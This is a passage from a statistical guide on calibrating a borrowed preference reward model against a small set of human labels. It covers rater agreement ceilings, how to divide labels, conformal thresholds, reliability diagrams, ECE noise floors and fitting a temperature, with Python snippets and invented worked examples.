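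Computing log loss and fitting a temperature require only one label per pair, but the team must still decide whose choice it wants to predict. If 70% of raters prefer A, the probability that a single random rater prefers A is 70%. For the majority of three raters it is 78%, for the majority of five 84%, and for the majority of the whole population 100%. A team that fits a temperature to majority votes of three and then reads the result as the chance that the next user prefers A will be overconfident. A team can also make the opposite mistake and read a single rater's probability as the majority's. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tried to predict the majority and found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with it on 72% of pairs from a chatbot benchmark, but its predictive probabilities had an ECE of 0.22. They point out that a judge can be as accurate as one human annotator and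 still overestimate how often the majority will agree with it.

### How far raters agree

Disagreement among raters limits how accurately any model can predict a single rater. Galatolo and Beloucif give an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and treat it as a ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling can be higher. If a share $q$ of raters prefers the more popular response in a given pair, two raters agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, but a perfect predictor matches a single rater with probability $q$. If every pair divides raters in the same proportion, 63% agreement means $q \approx 0.755$, a ceiling of about 75.5%. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 63%. Other mixtures give ceilings between these two values.

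A borrowed model with 72% accuracy could therefore be close to the limit, and refitting its head would gain little. Collecting a second label on 100 randomly chosen pairs gives an estimate of the agreement rate with a standard error of about 5 points. These second labels don't belong in the calibration set, and they can't determine where the ceiling lies between 63% and 75.5%. A third label doesn't help, because the chance that two or three raters all agree depends only on the average of $q(1-q)$.

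### Why more raters beat more labels per rater

Labels from the same rater are correlated too. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed what happens when $R$ randomly chosen raters each label $k$ pairs. Let $\hat L$ be a fixed model's average loss on these labels and $L$ its average loss over the whole population of raters and pairs, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

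$$|L-\hat L| \le \frac{1}{3R}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gR\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{k}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the loss among one rater's labels, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from rater to rater. Only the first is divided by $k$. If the number of raters stays fixed, collecting more labels from each rater shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged, so part of the error remains. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a newly drawn rater.

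The next table shows the size of the effect for illustrative variances $V_{\text{within}}=0.09$ and $V_{\text{between}}=0.01$, with $\delta=0.05$. The typical error is the standard deviation of $\hat L$, which is much smaller than the bound because the bound has to hold for any distribution with these variances.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Typical error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0.048 | 0.52 |
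| 5 | unlimited | 0.045 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

For estimating the preferences of a wider population, thirty raters giving ten labels each are better than five raters with unlimited time. Recruiting 300 people for one comparison each is rarely practical and gives them little time to learn the instructions, and thirty raters already bring most of the gain. A company that wants to reproduce the judgement of its own five editors should instead collect labels from all five.

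Storing a rater ID with every label lets the team check how much raters differ. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that ignoring raters' habits across items makes evaluations look more reliable than they are. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, modelling those habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100.

### Why a threshold needs its own labels

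A conformal threshold assumes that calibration pairs and new pairs are treated the same way. Refitting the head on the calibration pairs breaks this assumption because it adjusts the margins to those pairs' labels. In an extreme case, a head with 4,096 weights can usually fit 300 pairs perfectly, even if the labels are random. Raters would then never appear to choose the lower-scored response in the calibration pairs, and a threshold based on those margins would rule out that response far too often in new pairs.

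Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured the extra coverage error from using the same labels for both tuning and calibration in image classification. They used 2,500 calibration images for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 5,000 for ImageNet (1,000 classes).

| What they tuned | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
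| Two parameters per class | 1.13 points | 6.63 points |
| Last layer | 5.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Last layer, keeping the order of the classes | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

A borrower has fewer labels than this but only two classes, and Zeng and colleagues prove that tuning a temperature causes no extra error with two classes. The threshold scales with the margins, as does an abstention cut-off chosen on labelled pairs, so the borrower can use the same labels to fit the temperature and set the threshold.

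Choosing among candidate models creates a milder version of the same problem. If five refitted heads each have a true accuracy of 72% and make independent errors, the best will appear to reach about 76% by luck on a test of 200 pairs. Similar heads make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, chose among 400 models of protein structure data with 500 labels and a coverage target of 90%. Choosing the model and setting the threshold on the same labels gave 88.1% coverage. Splitting the labels in half gave 90.2%, with slightly wider prediction intervals. In simulations with only 100 labels, reusing them lowered coverage much more as the number of models grew. Their own method, which includes the new item in the selection step, reached 89.9% without a split. But it requires models fitted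 beforehand on other data, and it selects the one with the smallest prediction sets, not the lowest log loss.

With cross-fitting, a team can choose among candidates without setting aside labels for that purpose. The team divides the fitting labels into five groups, fits each candidate on four of them, measures its log loss on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group. It uses each label for both fitting and choosing, but never tests a model on labels that the model was fitted to. Finally, the team refits the chosen candidate on all five groups.

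The threshold still needs its own labels, because cross-fitted margins come from five slightly different models, none of them the one the team will use. Conformal methods for such margins exist, but their standard worst-case guarantee is only about 80% coverage when the user asks for 90%, though results are often better in practice. *SpeedCP* (2025) compared tuning two parameters by cross-validation on the calibration set with a half-and-half split, and found similar coverage. However, refitting thousands of head weights on the labels can distort the margins far more than tuning two parameters.

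### Dividing 150, 400 and 1,000 labels

Even with exchangeable pairs, a 90% threshold gives 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. With $n$ calibration labels, coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/(n+2)}$. In the divisions below, every first label is on a different prompt.

| Total labels | Fitting and choosing | Setting the threshold | Second labels | Standard deviation of coverage |
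|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | The same 150, for a temperature only | 150 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| 400 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1.5 points |

With 150 labels, a team should commit to temperature scaling before it looks at the data. It can then use all 150 labels both to fit the temperature and to evaluate the calibration, whereas refitting the reward model's head would require splitting the labels, leaving too few for either task.

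With 400 labels, the team can use five groups of 32 to compare temperature scaling with one or two more flexible calibration maps and a strongly regularized refit of the reward model's head. The standard error of accuracy on these 160 pairs is 3.5 percentage points, so the team should adopt a more complicated candidate only if it wins clearly. The 40 second labels are for pairs in the fitting set and give only a rough estimate of rater agreement.

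With 1,000 labels, each cross-fitted head trains on 400, which is enough to test a restrained refit fairly. Moving another 100 labels to the calibration set would lower the standard deviation of coverage only from 1.5 to 1.3 percentage points, so those labels are probably more useful for fitting.

The division must be random and must not depend on the labels. If someone moves surprising pairs out of the calibration set, the remaining pairs are no longer exchangeable with new ones. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) shows that weights can repair such a split when the assignment probabilities are known, but they aren't known when someone moves pairs by hand. The calibration labels can also give a fair estimate of the finished model's accuracy and log loss, as long as the team fitted nothing to them. If the team changes the head because it dislikes the result,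 the labels have influenced the choice of head, so the new head needs a fresh calibration set.

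## Measuring how far the borrowed model is off

Before fitting anything, a team can use its fitting labels to check how closely the borrowed model's probabilities match the raters' choices. The team should not look at the calibration set at this stage.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability. The team converts each pair's margin to a probability, sorts the pairs into bins and draws one point per bin. A point's horizontal position is the mean predicted probability in its bin, and its vertical position is the share of the bin's pairs in which the rater chose the first response. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal.

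The order of the items in a pair must not depend on which one was preferred. In the dataset used in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item is always second and every pair is labeled 1, so the paper's diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Half the range is enough if the horizontal axis shows the model's confidence in its own pick and the vertical axis shows how often raters agreed, but the diagram is useless if the horizontal axis shows the probability of the known winner.

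The team can put each pair in random order or, as *RewardUQ* does, count it in both orders. Counting both orders makes the diagram symmetric about its centre, so the right half contains all the information. Ten bins with both orders therefore give the same ECE as five bins of confidence between 50% and 100%. Here is an invented example with 300 pairs:

| Model's confidence in its pick | Pairs | Mean confidence | Raters agreed |
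|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 52% |
| 60–70% | 45 | 65% | 60% |
| 70–80% | 45 | 75% | 64% |
| 80–90% | 60 | 85% | 70% |
| 90–100% | 100 | 96% | 82% |

The ECE is 0.105. Mean confidence is 79% and accuracy is 69%, a difference of 10.5 percentage points. The two figures match because the model is overconfident in every bin. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which a team can calculate without bins.

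Counting each pair in both orders can hide a reward model's bias toward one system. If the model overrates system A, the points lie below the diagonal throughout when A's response always comes first, but they can lie exactly on it when both orders are counted. A team that compares two systems should also draw the diagram with one system always first.

### How much error chance alone produces

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. If raters have a 72% chance of choosing the first response in each of 30 pairs, the share in which they choose it will usually differ from 72% by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

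For a calibrated model, the difference between the observed and expected number of wins in a bin has a variance equal to the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over its pairs. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \frac{0.80}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in B_m}p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

With 300 pairs spread evenly over ten bins and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.20 (as for predictions of about 72% or 28%), the floor is 0.065. Counting each pair in both orders pools each bin with its mirror image, which lowers the floor by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

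| Pairs | Floor, one random order | Floor, both orders | Exceeded by chance 1 time in 20, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

Real margins don't fill the bins evenly, so a team should simulate the floor for its own predictions. To simulate a perfectly calibrated model, the team draws an artificial label for each pair with the predicted probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this 2,000 times. The average simulated ECE is the floor, and the share of simulated values above the real ECE is a p-value. The code below does this and then runs a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing prompts with replacement.

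```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def ece(p, y, bins=10):
    p, y = np.r_[p, 1 - p], np.r_[y, 1 - y]      # both orders
    k = np.minimum((bins * p).astype(int), bins - 1)
    return np.abs(np.bincount(k, weights=y - p)).sum() / len(p)

# p: predicted probability that the rater picks the first response
floor = [ece(p, rng.binomial(1, p)) for _ in range(2000)]

# loss_old, loss_new: log loss of each pair before and after a repair
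rows = [np.flatnonzero(prompt == g) for g in np.unique(prompt)]
gain = []
for _ in range(2000):
    draw = rng.integers(len(rows), size=len(rows))
    i = np.concatenate([rows[j] for j in draw])
    gain.append(np.mean(loss_old[i] - loss_new[i]))
```

The function adds the flipped copies after the simulation draws the labels. Drawing separate labels for the copies would give the right average floor but too narrow a spread, because it would treat 300 judgements as 600. In the invented example, the floor is about 0.04 and chance alone would produce an ECE above 0.06 about one time in twenty, so an ECE of 0.105 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

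The bootstrap draws whole prompts because pairs from the same prompt tend to share errors. It works well for differences in log loss but badly for the ECE. Each resample adds noise to the noise already in the sample, so a calibrated model with a typical ECE of 0.046 on 300 pairs would have an average bootstrap ECE of about 0.065. The resulting interval can lie well above the true ECE of zero.

Statisticians have proposed subtracting an estimate of the bias from the ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that this brings the ECE closer to its true value, especially with many bins or few samples. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that the corrected ECE can be slightly negative, and that tests based on the uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. Reporting the raw ECE next to its simulated floor gives readers much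 the same information as the correction.

### Comparing repairs by log loss

ECE is also a poor way to choose between repairs. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), ECE's upward bias grows as the true error shrinks, so ECE overstates the remaining error most for the best repairs. Suppose two repairs leave true errors of 4 and 2 percentage points in every bin. With 300 pairs counted in both orders, their expected ECEs are about 0.057 and 0.049, while a perfect repair would score 0.046. ECE varies by about 0.016 from sample to sample, so these differences are easy to miss.

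The bias also differs between models. If one calibrated model gives 55% to its pick on every pair and another has confidence spread evenly from 50% to 100%, their expected ECEs on 300 pairs are about 0.02 and 0.04. The first is lower because all its pairs share one bin. A team choosing by ECE would usually keep the first model, which is less informative. Log loss ranks them correctly, with expected values of 0.69 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

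Log loss needs no bins, and its average on fresh pairs is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. To compare two repairs, the team can subtract one's loss from the other's on each pair and calculate a standard error for the average difference. In the invented example, if every pair sits at its bin's mean confidence, a temperature of 2 chosen in advance lowers the log loss from 0.66 to 0.59. The standard error of this improvement is 0.024, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.11. If a repair was fitted to the same labels used to measure it, the team should use the cross-fitted losses.

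Comparisons by log loss are still noisy when the sample is small. For the two repairs with errors of 4 and 2 points, the expected difference in log loss is about 0.003, roughly the same as its standard error. In a case like this, the team should keep the simpler repair.

### Published measurements

An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), found that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project was substantially overconfident on a dataset of summaries that was part of its training data. The researchers then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

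| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus the ECE, or about 87% in English and 86% with translated responses. Confidence would then have barely fallen while accuracy dropped by almost 7 points.

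LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Light damage to the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence. Under heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text, but they caution that the original preference labels may not apply to heavily damaged responses. A borrower's new responses are more likely to resemble the lightly damaged ones, where calibration was worst.

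More recent reward models can do better when their developers check calibration during training. *RewardUQ* compared four methods of estimating uncertainty on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using three training datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The ECE mostly stayed below 0.10 on the original RewardBench. But *RewardUQ* first limited the ECE on validation data to 0.05 when choosing training settings, and few borrowers can assume that their model's settings were chosen this way.

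The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods that train one or more small heads on frozen features did much better when the features came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model than from a general language model. They improved in accuracy and in the share of predictions that were both confident and correct, which doesn't show that their ECE was lower. Smaller models placed most predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident on the rest. As model size increased, the study's combined score improved by less and less, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

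Thies and colleagues compared released models on RewardBench 2. They calculated each model's probability that each of the four responses was the best, and grouped these probabilities into ten equal-width bins. They left out the category with several correct answers. Calibration and accuracy were less strongly correlated for mathematics and precise instruction following than for safety and staying on topic. They suggest that confidence is less informative in mathematics because a small slip can ruin an answer.

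These results measure how well a model identifies a benchmark's correct answer, not how well it predicts a particular panel of raters. The printed formula also has a problem, because it divides each raw score by the sum of the four. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would give "probabilities" of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. Exponentiating the scores first, as Bradley-Terry requires, gives 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The paper exponentiates scores for its other models, so this may be only a notation error, but anyone repeating the test should check.

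Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 0.028 for WildReward and 0.088 for ArmoRM, both measured after recalibration. They fitted $\sigma(a\,d+b)$ on half of a benchmark's pairs and tested it on the other half, where the margin $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. They don't specify the labels used in the fit. If every label were 1, the best fit would predict almost 100% for every pair and the ECE would be close to zero for both models. ArmoRM's 0.088 makes it unlikely that they labelled the pairs this way. They probably used the size of the margin to predict whether the model's pick was right, which is a sound test. Because the figures show the error left after fitting two parameters, they can't be compared with a borrowed model's raw ECE.

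Some ECEs are for a different kind of prediction. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports ECEs from 0.27 for an ordinary language model down to 0.05 for its best reward model, but these are for predicting whether a single response is bad, normal or good.

Studies that test reward models on fresh human judgements mostly report accuracy or correlation. *DualEval* (2026) compared a public reward model with human choices between chatbot responses, excluding ties. The model agreed with people on 57% of 195 coding pairs, 60% of 376 general pairs and 71% of 120 mathematics pairs. To be well calibrated, a model with such accuracy must give modest probabilities. If its mean confidence on the coding pairs were 75%, its ECE there would be at least 0.75 − 0.57 = 0.18.

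*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, gave about as large a reward difference on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs with high agreement. Suppose raters split 55 to 45 on half of all pairs and 95 to 5 on the other half, and the model gives every pair the same reward margin. A temperature that converts this margin to a preference probability of 75% makes the model calibrated on average, but leaves it 20 points too confident on the contested pairs and 20 points too cautious on the others.

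*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Six highly ranked reward models agreed less with people on pairs of similar quality and on pairs that people disagreed about. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration, because correlations usually fall when a sample contains only small differences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) drew diagrams for open reward models before and after recalibration, but it tested the Skywork model on Skywork's own preference data. None of these four studies gives a pairwise ECE for a popular open model on fresh human labels, so a borrower has to measure it.

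### Reading the result

If the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, the model's probabilities rise too steeply with the margin, and the model is overconfident. In the invented example, a confidence of 96% corresponds to a margin of 3.18, but agreement of 82% corresponds to a margin of only 1.52. In the next bin down, the margins are 1.73 and 0.85. In both bins, the model's margin is about twice what it should be, so a temperature near 2 would correct them. If this ratio differed clearly between well-filled bins, one temperature would not be enough. Bins near 50% help little in estimating the ratio. With 45 pairs, agreement of 60% has a standard error of 7 points, so the implied ratio is very uncertain.

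If the points form a curve steeper than the diagonal, the model is underconfident, meaning its probabilities rise more slowly than its accuracy. WildReward would show this pattern if someone applied the logistic function to its raw margins. Its scores run only from 1 to 4, and about half of its margins are below 0.2, which the logistic function turns into at most 55%. Judging by the accuracies that Peng and colleagues report, the model is right on roughly 70% of those pairs, so it needs a temperature below 1.

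**Errors in one category.** The overall diagram can look good while one category is badly off. If the public model in *DualEval* had a mean confidence of 65% on both coding and mathematics, it would be 8 points overconfident on coding and 6 points underconfident on mathematics, and these errors would mostly cancel when pooled. A team should compare mean confidence with accuracy in each category, using categories it chose before looking at the labels.

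Such comparisons are imprecise with a few hundred labels. If 300 pairs fall evenly into five categories, the accuracy measured in each has a 95% interval of about ±11 points. Even if the model is calibrated in all five, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear miscalibrated in a test at the usual 5% level. Before fitting a separate correction for a category that appears miscalibrated, the team should collect another 150 labels in it, which would narrow its interval to about ±6 points.

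## Fitting a temperature

The hypothetical reliability diagram suggested a temperature near 2, but not how to weight the bins. Logistic regression solves this by fitting the temperature to all the preference pairs at once.

### One slope and no intercept

Let $z_i$ be the margin for pair $i$, and let $y_i$ again be 1 if the rater chose the first response. Temperature scaling predicts

$$p_i = \sigma(\beta z_i), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{T}.$$

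This is a logistic regression with the margin as its only predictor and $\beta$ as its slope. An ordinary logistic regression would also fit an intercept $a$ and predict $\sigma(a+\beta z_i)$. For preference pairs the intercept has to be zero. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the margin, and it must also turn $p$ into $1-p$. Since $1-\sigma(u)=\sigma(-u)$, this requires

$$a-\beta z = -(a+\beta z),$$

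which holds only if $a=0$. Any other intercept would predict a preference for one position even when the two scores are equal.

Leaving out the intercept also makes the fit safe for datasets that list the chosen response first. The loss is then the Bradley-Terry training loss with every margin multiplied by $\beta$, and the pairs that the model ordered wrongly keep the slope from growing too large. With an intercept, the software would predict 100% for every pair. Entering every pair in both orders doesn't change the slope, but standard software will then report a standard error that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because it counts each judgement twice.

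### The best slope and its standard error

With $p_i=\sigma(\beta z_i)$, the log loss becomes a function of the slope alone, $L(\beta)$. Its derivative is

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\big(\sigma(\beta z_i)-y_i\big).$$

Pairs that the model ordered correctly pull the temperature down and pairs that it ordered wrongly push it up, as *PseudoCal* (2023) notes for classifiers in general. At the best slope the two forces balance:

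$$\sum_i z_i\,y_i = \sum_i z_i\,\sigma(\beta z_i).$$

The condition is easier to read if the higher-scoring response in each pair comes first. Then $y_i$ is 1 when the rater agreed with the model, and the total margin over the pairs where they agreed must equal the total the model predicts. An agreement at a margin of 4 therefore counts four times as much as one at a margin of 1.

The second derivative is the average of $z_i^2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is never negative, so the loss has no local minima to trap a solver. Without the $1/n$, the same sum is the Fisher information, and it gives the standard error of the slope:

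$$\text{SE}(\beta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

This formula assumes independent pairs and a correct model. The code below uses a more robust version, which adds up $z_i(y_i-p_i)$ within each prompt, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the Fisher information.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import brentq
from scipy.special import expit            # the logistic function

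# z: margin; y: 1 if the rater chose the first response; prompt: prompt ID
def gradient(b):
    return np.sum(z * (expit(b * z) - y))

b = brentq(gradient, -100, 100)            # slope, 1/T
p = expit(b * z)
info = np.sum(z**2 * p * (1 - p))
totals = [np.sum((z * (y - p))[prompt == g]) for g in np.unique(prompt)]
se = np.sqrt(np.sum(np.square(totals))) / info
low, high = b - 1.96 * se, b + 1.96 * se   # T lies between 1/high and 1/low
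```

The last line applies only when `low` is positive. Computing the interval for the slope and inverting its ends is better than putting a symmetric interval around $T$, because the uncertainty in $T$ is asymmetric.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has 300 labelled pairs on 300 prompts. In 150 of them the margin is 1 and raters agree with the model 66% of the time. In the other 150 the margin is 4 and they agree 85% of the time. After dividing both sides by 150, the condition for the best slope is

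$$1\times0.66+4\times0.85 = 4.06 = \sigma(\beta)+4\,\sigma(4\beta).$$

The solution is $\beta\approx0.458$, so $T\approx2.2$.

| Margin | Raters agree | Predicted before | Predicted after | Share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 73% | 61% | 11% |
| 4 | 85% | 98% | 86% | 89% |

The log loss falls from 0.64 to 0.53. Most of the gain comes from the large margins, where the model was 13 points too confident. At a margin of 1, the fit overcorrects and leaves the model about 5 points underconfident. Fitted separately, the small-margin pairs would give a temperature of 1.5 and the large-margin pairs 2.3. The difference between the two slopes is only about 1.3 standard errors, so these data don't justify rejecting a single temperature.

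The Fisher information is $150\times(0.237+1.905)\approx321$, so the standard error of the slope is $1/\sqrt{321}\approx0.056$. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.35 to 0.57, which corresponds to temperatures from 1.8 to 2.9. The pairs with large margins supply 89% of the information because each pair's contribution is weighted by the square of its margin. If all 300 pairs had a margin of 1 and the same true slope, the interval for the temperature would be 1.4 to 4.4.

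More labels narrow the interval slowly. In the next table, only the number of pairs changes, and the mix of margins stays the same. The first row is a rough estimate because the normal approximation is poor with so few labels.

| Labels | 95% interval for $T$ | Predicted agreement at a margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0 to no upper limit | 50–98% |
| 150 | 1.6 to 3.3 | 77–92% |
| 300 | 1.8 to 2.9 | 80–91% |
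| 500 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 82–90% |
| 11,026 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 85–87% |

With 300 labels, the prediction at a margin of 4 is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, which is good enough to replace the uncalibrated 98%. The fitted temperature is less useful for setting a strict cut-off. At a temperature of 2.2, a predicted probability of 95% requires a margin of about 6.4, but across the interval for $T$ the required margin ranges from 5.2 to 8.4. No pair in the example has a margin as large as 6.4, so the cut-off would also rest on extrapolation.

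A small ECE after fitting doesn't prove that the probabilities are right. Errors with opposite signs, like the two in this example, cancel if they fall into the same bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* rescaled an image classifier's confidence and measured the remaining error with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

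### Wrong labels and majority votes

A fitted temperature reflects both the scale of the reward model's scores and the inconsistency of the raters, and the labels can't separate the two. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers the weights that users put on different rewards, points out that doubling all the weights and the temperature leaves every choice probability the same. A temperature of 2 can therefore mean that the scores are inflated, that the raters are inconsistent, or both.

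Random label errors make this a practical problem. Suppose each recorded choice is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair. Raters then appear to choose the first response with probability

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta z),$$

which can never exceed $1-\varepsilon$. With 10% errors, even a pair on which every careful rater agrees shows only 90% agreement. The fit can reproduce that ceiling only by flattening all the predictions, so it inflates $T$.

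The next table shows the size of the effect for a model that is perfectly calibrated for a single careful rater. Half of its margins are 1 and half are 4.

| Labels | Agreement at margin 1 | Agreement at margin 4 | Fitted $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful rater | 73% | 98% | 1.0 |
| 5% random errors | 71% | 93% | 1.4 |
| 10% random errors | 68% | 89% | 1.8 |
| 20% errors at margin 1, none at margin 4 | 64% | 98% | 1.2 |
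| Majority of three careful raters | 82% | 99.9% | 0.6 |

If one rater in ten clicks without reading and the order of the responses is random, the error rate is 5%. Those errors alone would make a calibrated model look clearly overconfident and so inflate the fitted temperature. The inflated temperature is roughly right for predicting the next recorded label, careless clicks included, but too high for predicting what a careful user would prefer.

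Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, observed a shift in this direction. They replaced some labels with wrong ones, then trained a model that picks among named options, such as the department that should handle a ticket. The training software fitted the temperatures on a slice of the same corrupted file, and they tested the model on clean labels. With no added errors, mean confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% random errors, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. The wrong labels affected both the training and the temperature fit, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. At 10% errors the ECE was 6.4%, against 7.0% with no added errors, so the ECE alone would not have revealed the change from overconfidence to underconfidence.

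If the team knows $\varepsilon$, it can put the formula above into the log loss, fit $\beta$, and then use $\sigma(\beta z)$ alone for its predictions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes a related approach, choosing the temperature that minimises a calibration error corrected for a known noise level. Estimating $\varepsilon$ is harder. The team can't use the disagreement rate between two raters, because it includes real differences of taste, which the temperature should reflect if the goal is to predict one random rater. It can mix in control pairs with an obvious answer, but it needs many of them. If raters get 2 of 30 wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

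The error rate may not be constant either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators make more mistakes when the preference is slight than when it is strong. If slight preferences go with small margins, the errors fall on pairs that carry little information about the temperature, and the fitted temperature rises only to 1.2 (fourth row of the table). Correcting those labels for a constant 10% error rate would overshoot slightly, to 0.94. I expect the correction to matter most when careless clicking is common, because such clicking causes errors on easy pairs as often as on hard ones.

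Majority votes have the opposite effect. In the table, they lower the fitted temperature to 0.6, although 1.0 is correct for a single rater. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used image and text classifiers to compare temperatures fitted to a single hard label per item with temperatures fitted to the full distribution of human labels. The hard-label temperatures gave Brier scores against the human distributions that were worse by 0.002 to 0.134 across all nine configurations.

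### Extreme margins, chance-level models and opposing groups

A few pairs with huge margins can dominate the fit if the rater disagrees with the model on them. Each one contributes nearly its whole margin to the gradient of the loss with respect to the slope. When the rater agrees, such a pair has almost no effect, because the predicted probability is already close to 100%. In the worked example, adding one pair with a margin of 20 on which the rater disagreed with the model raises the temperature from 2.2 to 2.5. Adding three raises it to 3.3 and lowers the prediction at a margin of 4 to 77%, although raters agreed with the model on 85% of the pairs with that margin.

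The text behind very large margins is often worth reading, since an empty or truncated response can produce them. The team shouldn't delete pairs because the rater disagreed with the model, as this would bias the temperature downwards. It can instead cap all margins at a fixed size, chosen without looking at the labels, and apply the same cap when the model is used. Refitting without the pairs that have the largest margins shows how much the temperature depends on them.

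When a model is no better than chance, the best slope is zero and $T$ is infinite. Suppose raters in the example agreed with the model on 52% of pairs at both margins. The slope would be 0.024 with a standard error of 0.040, which gives a temperature of about 43 and an interval from 10 to infinity. A program that searches only for temperatures between 0.1 and 10 would return 10 without flagging a problem. Fitting and reporting the slope is safer. A negative slope means that raters tend to prefer the lower-scored response. No positive temperature can represent that preference, so the best prediction temperature scaling can give is 50% for every pair. At the other extreme, if raters agree with the model on every pair, the slope grows without limit and $T$ goes to zero.

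A single fitted temperature misses errors that cancel out between categories. Suppose the model predicts 75% on every pair, and raters agree with it on 60% of the coding pairs and 90% of an equal number of mathematics pairs. Coding needs a temperature of 2.7 and mathematics needs 0.5, but the temperature fitted to all the pairs is 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged. More labels from the same mixture would only make the team more certain of that value.

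### Temperature scaling on preference reward models

In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training replaces hard preference labels with softer targets, such as 95% instead of 100%. They fitted a separate temperature to each of 60 small reward models by minimizing log loss on 11,026 pairs, then tested each temperature on 11,535 pairs with different prompts.

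For the standard Bradley-Terry models trained on hard labels, the log loss after fitting was 0.514, the Brier score 0.172 and the accuracy 73.6%. A predictor that assigned a 73.6% probability to the model's pick on every pair would have a log loss of about 0.577, so the size of the margins helped indicate which picks were right. Soft targets had shrunk the average margin by 10% to 18%, depending on how the researchers assigned them, but once each model had its own temperature, the log losses of the four Bradley-Terry versions differed by at most 0.002. Smaller margins therefore don't by themselves make a model worse, as long as someone fits a temperature before reading the margins as probabilities.

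Lin and colleagues don't report the fitted temperatures or the losses before fitting, so we can't tell from their results how much fitting helped. Their task was also much easier than a borrower's. They had about 37 times as many pairs as a team with 300, and they knew the training data because they trained the models themselves on the same public datasets. About nine tenths of the pool they sampled for calibration and test pairs came from two versions of UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI. The paper also uses the term "calibrated scaling" for a different operation, which multiplies one model's scores so that their average margin matches another model's. This operation needs no labels and doesn't make the probabilities match anyone's choices.

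### Temperature scaling on process reward models

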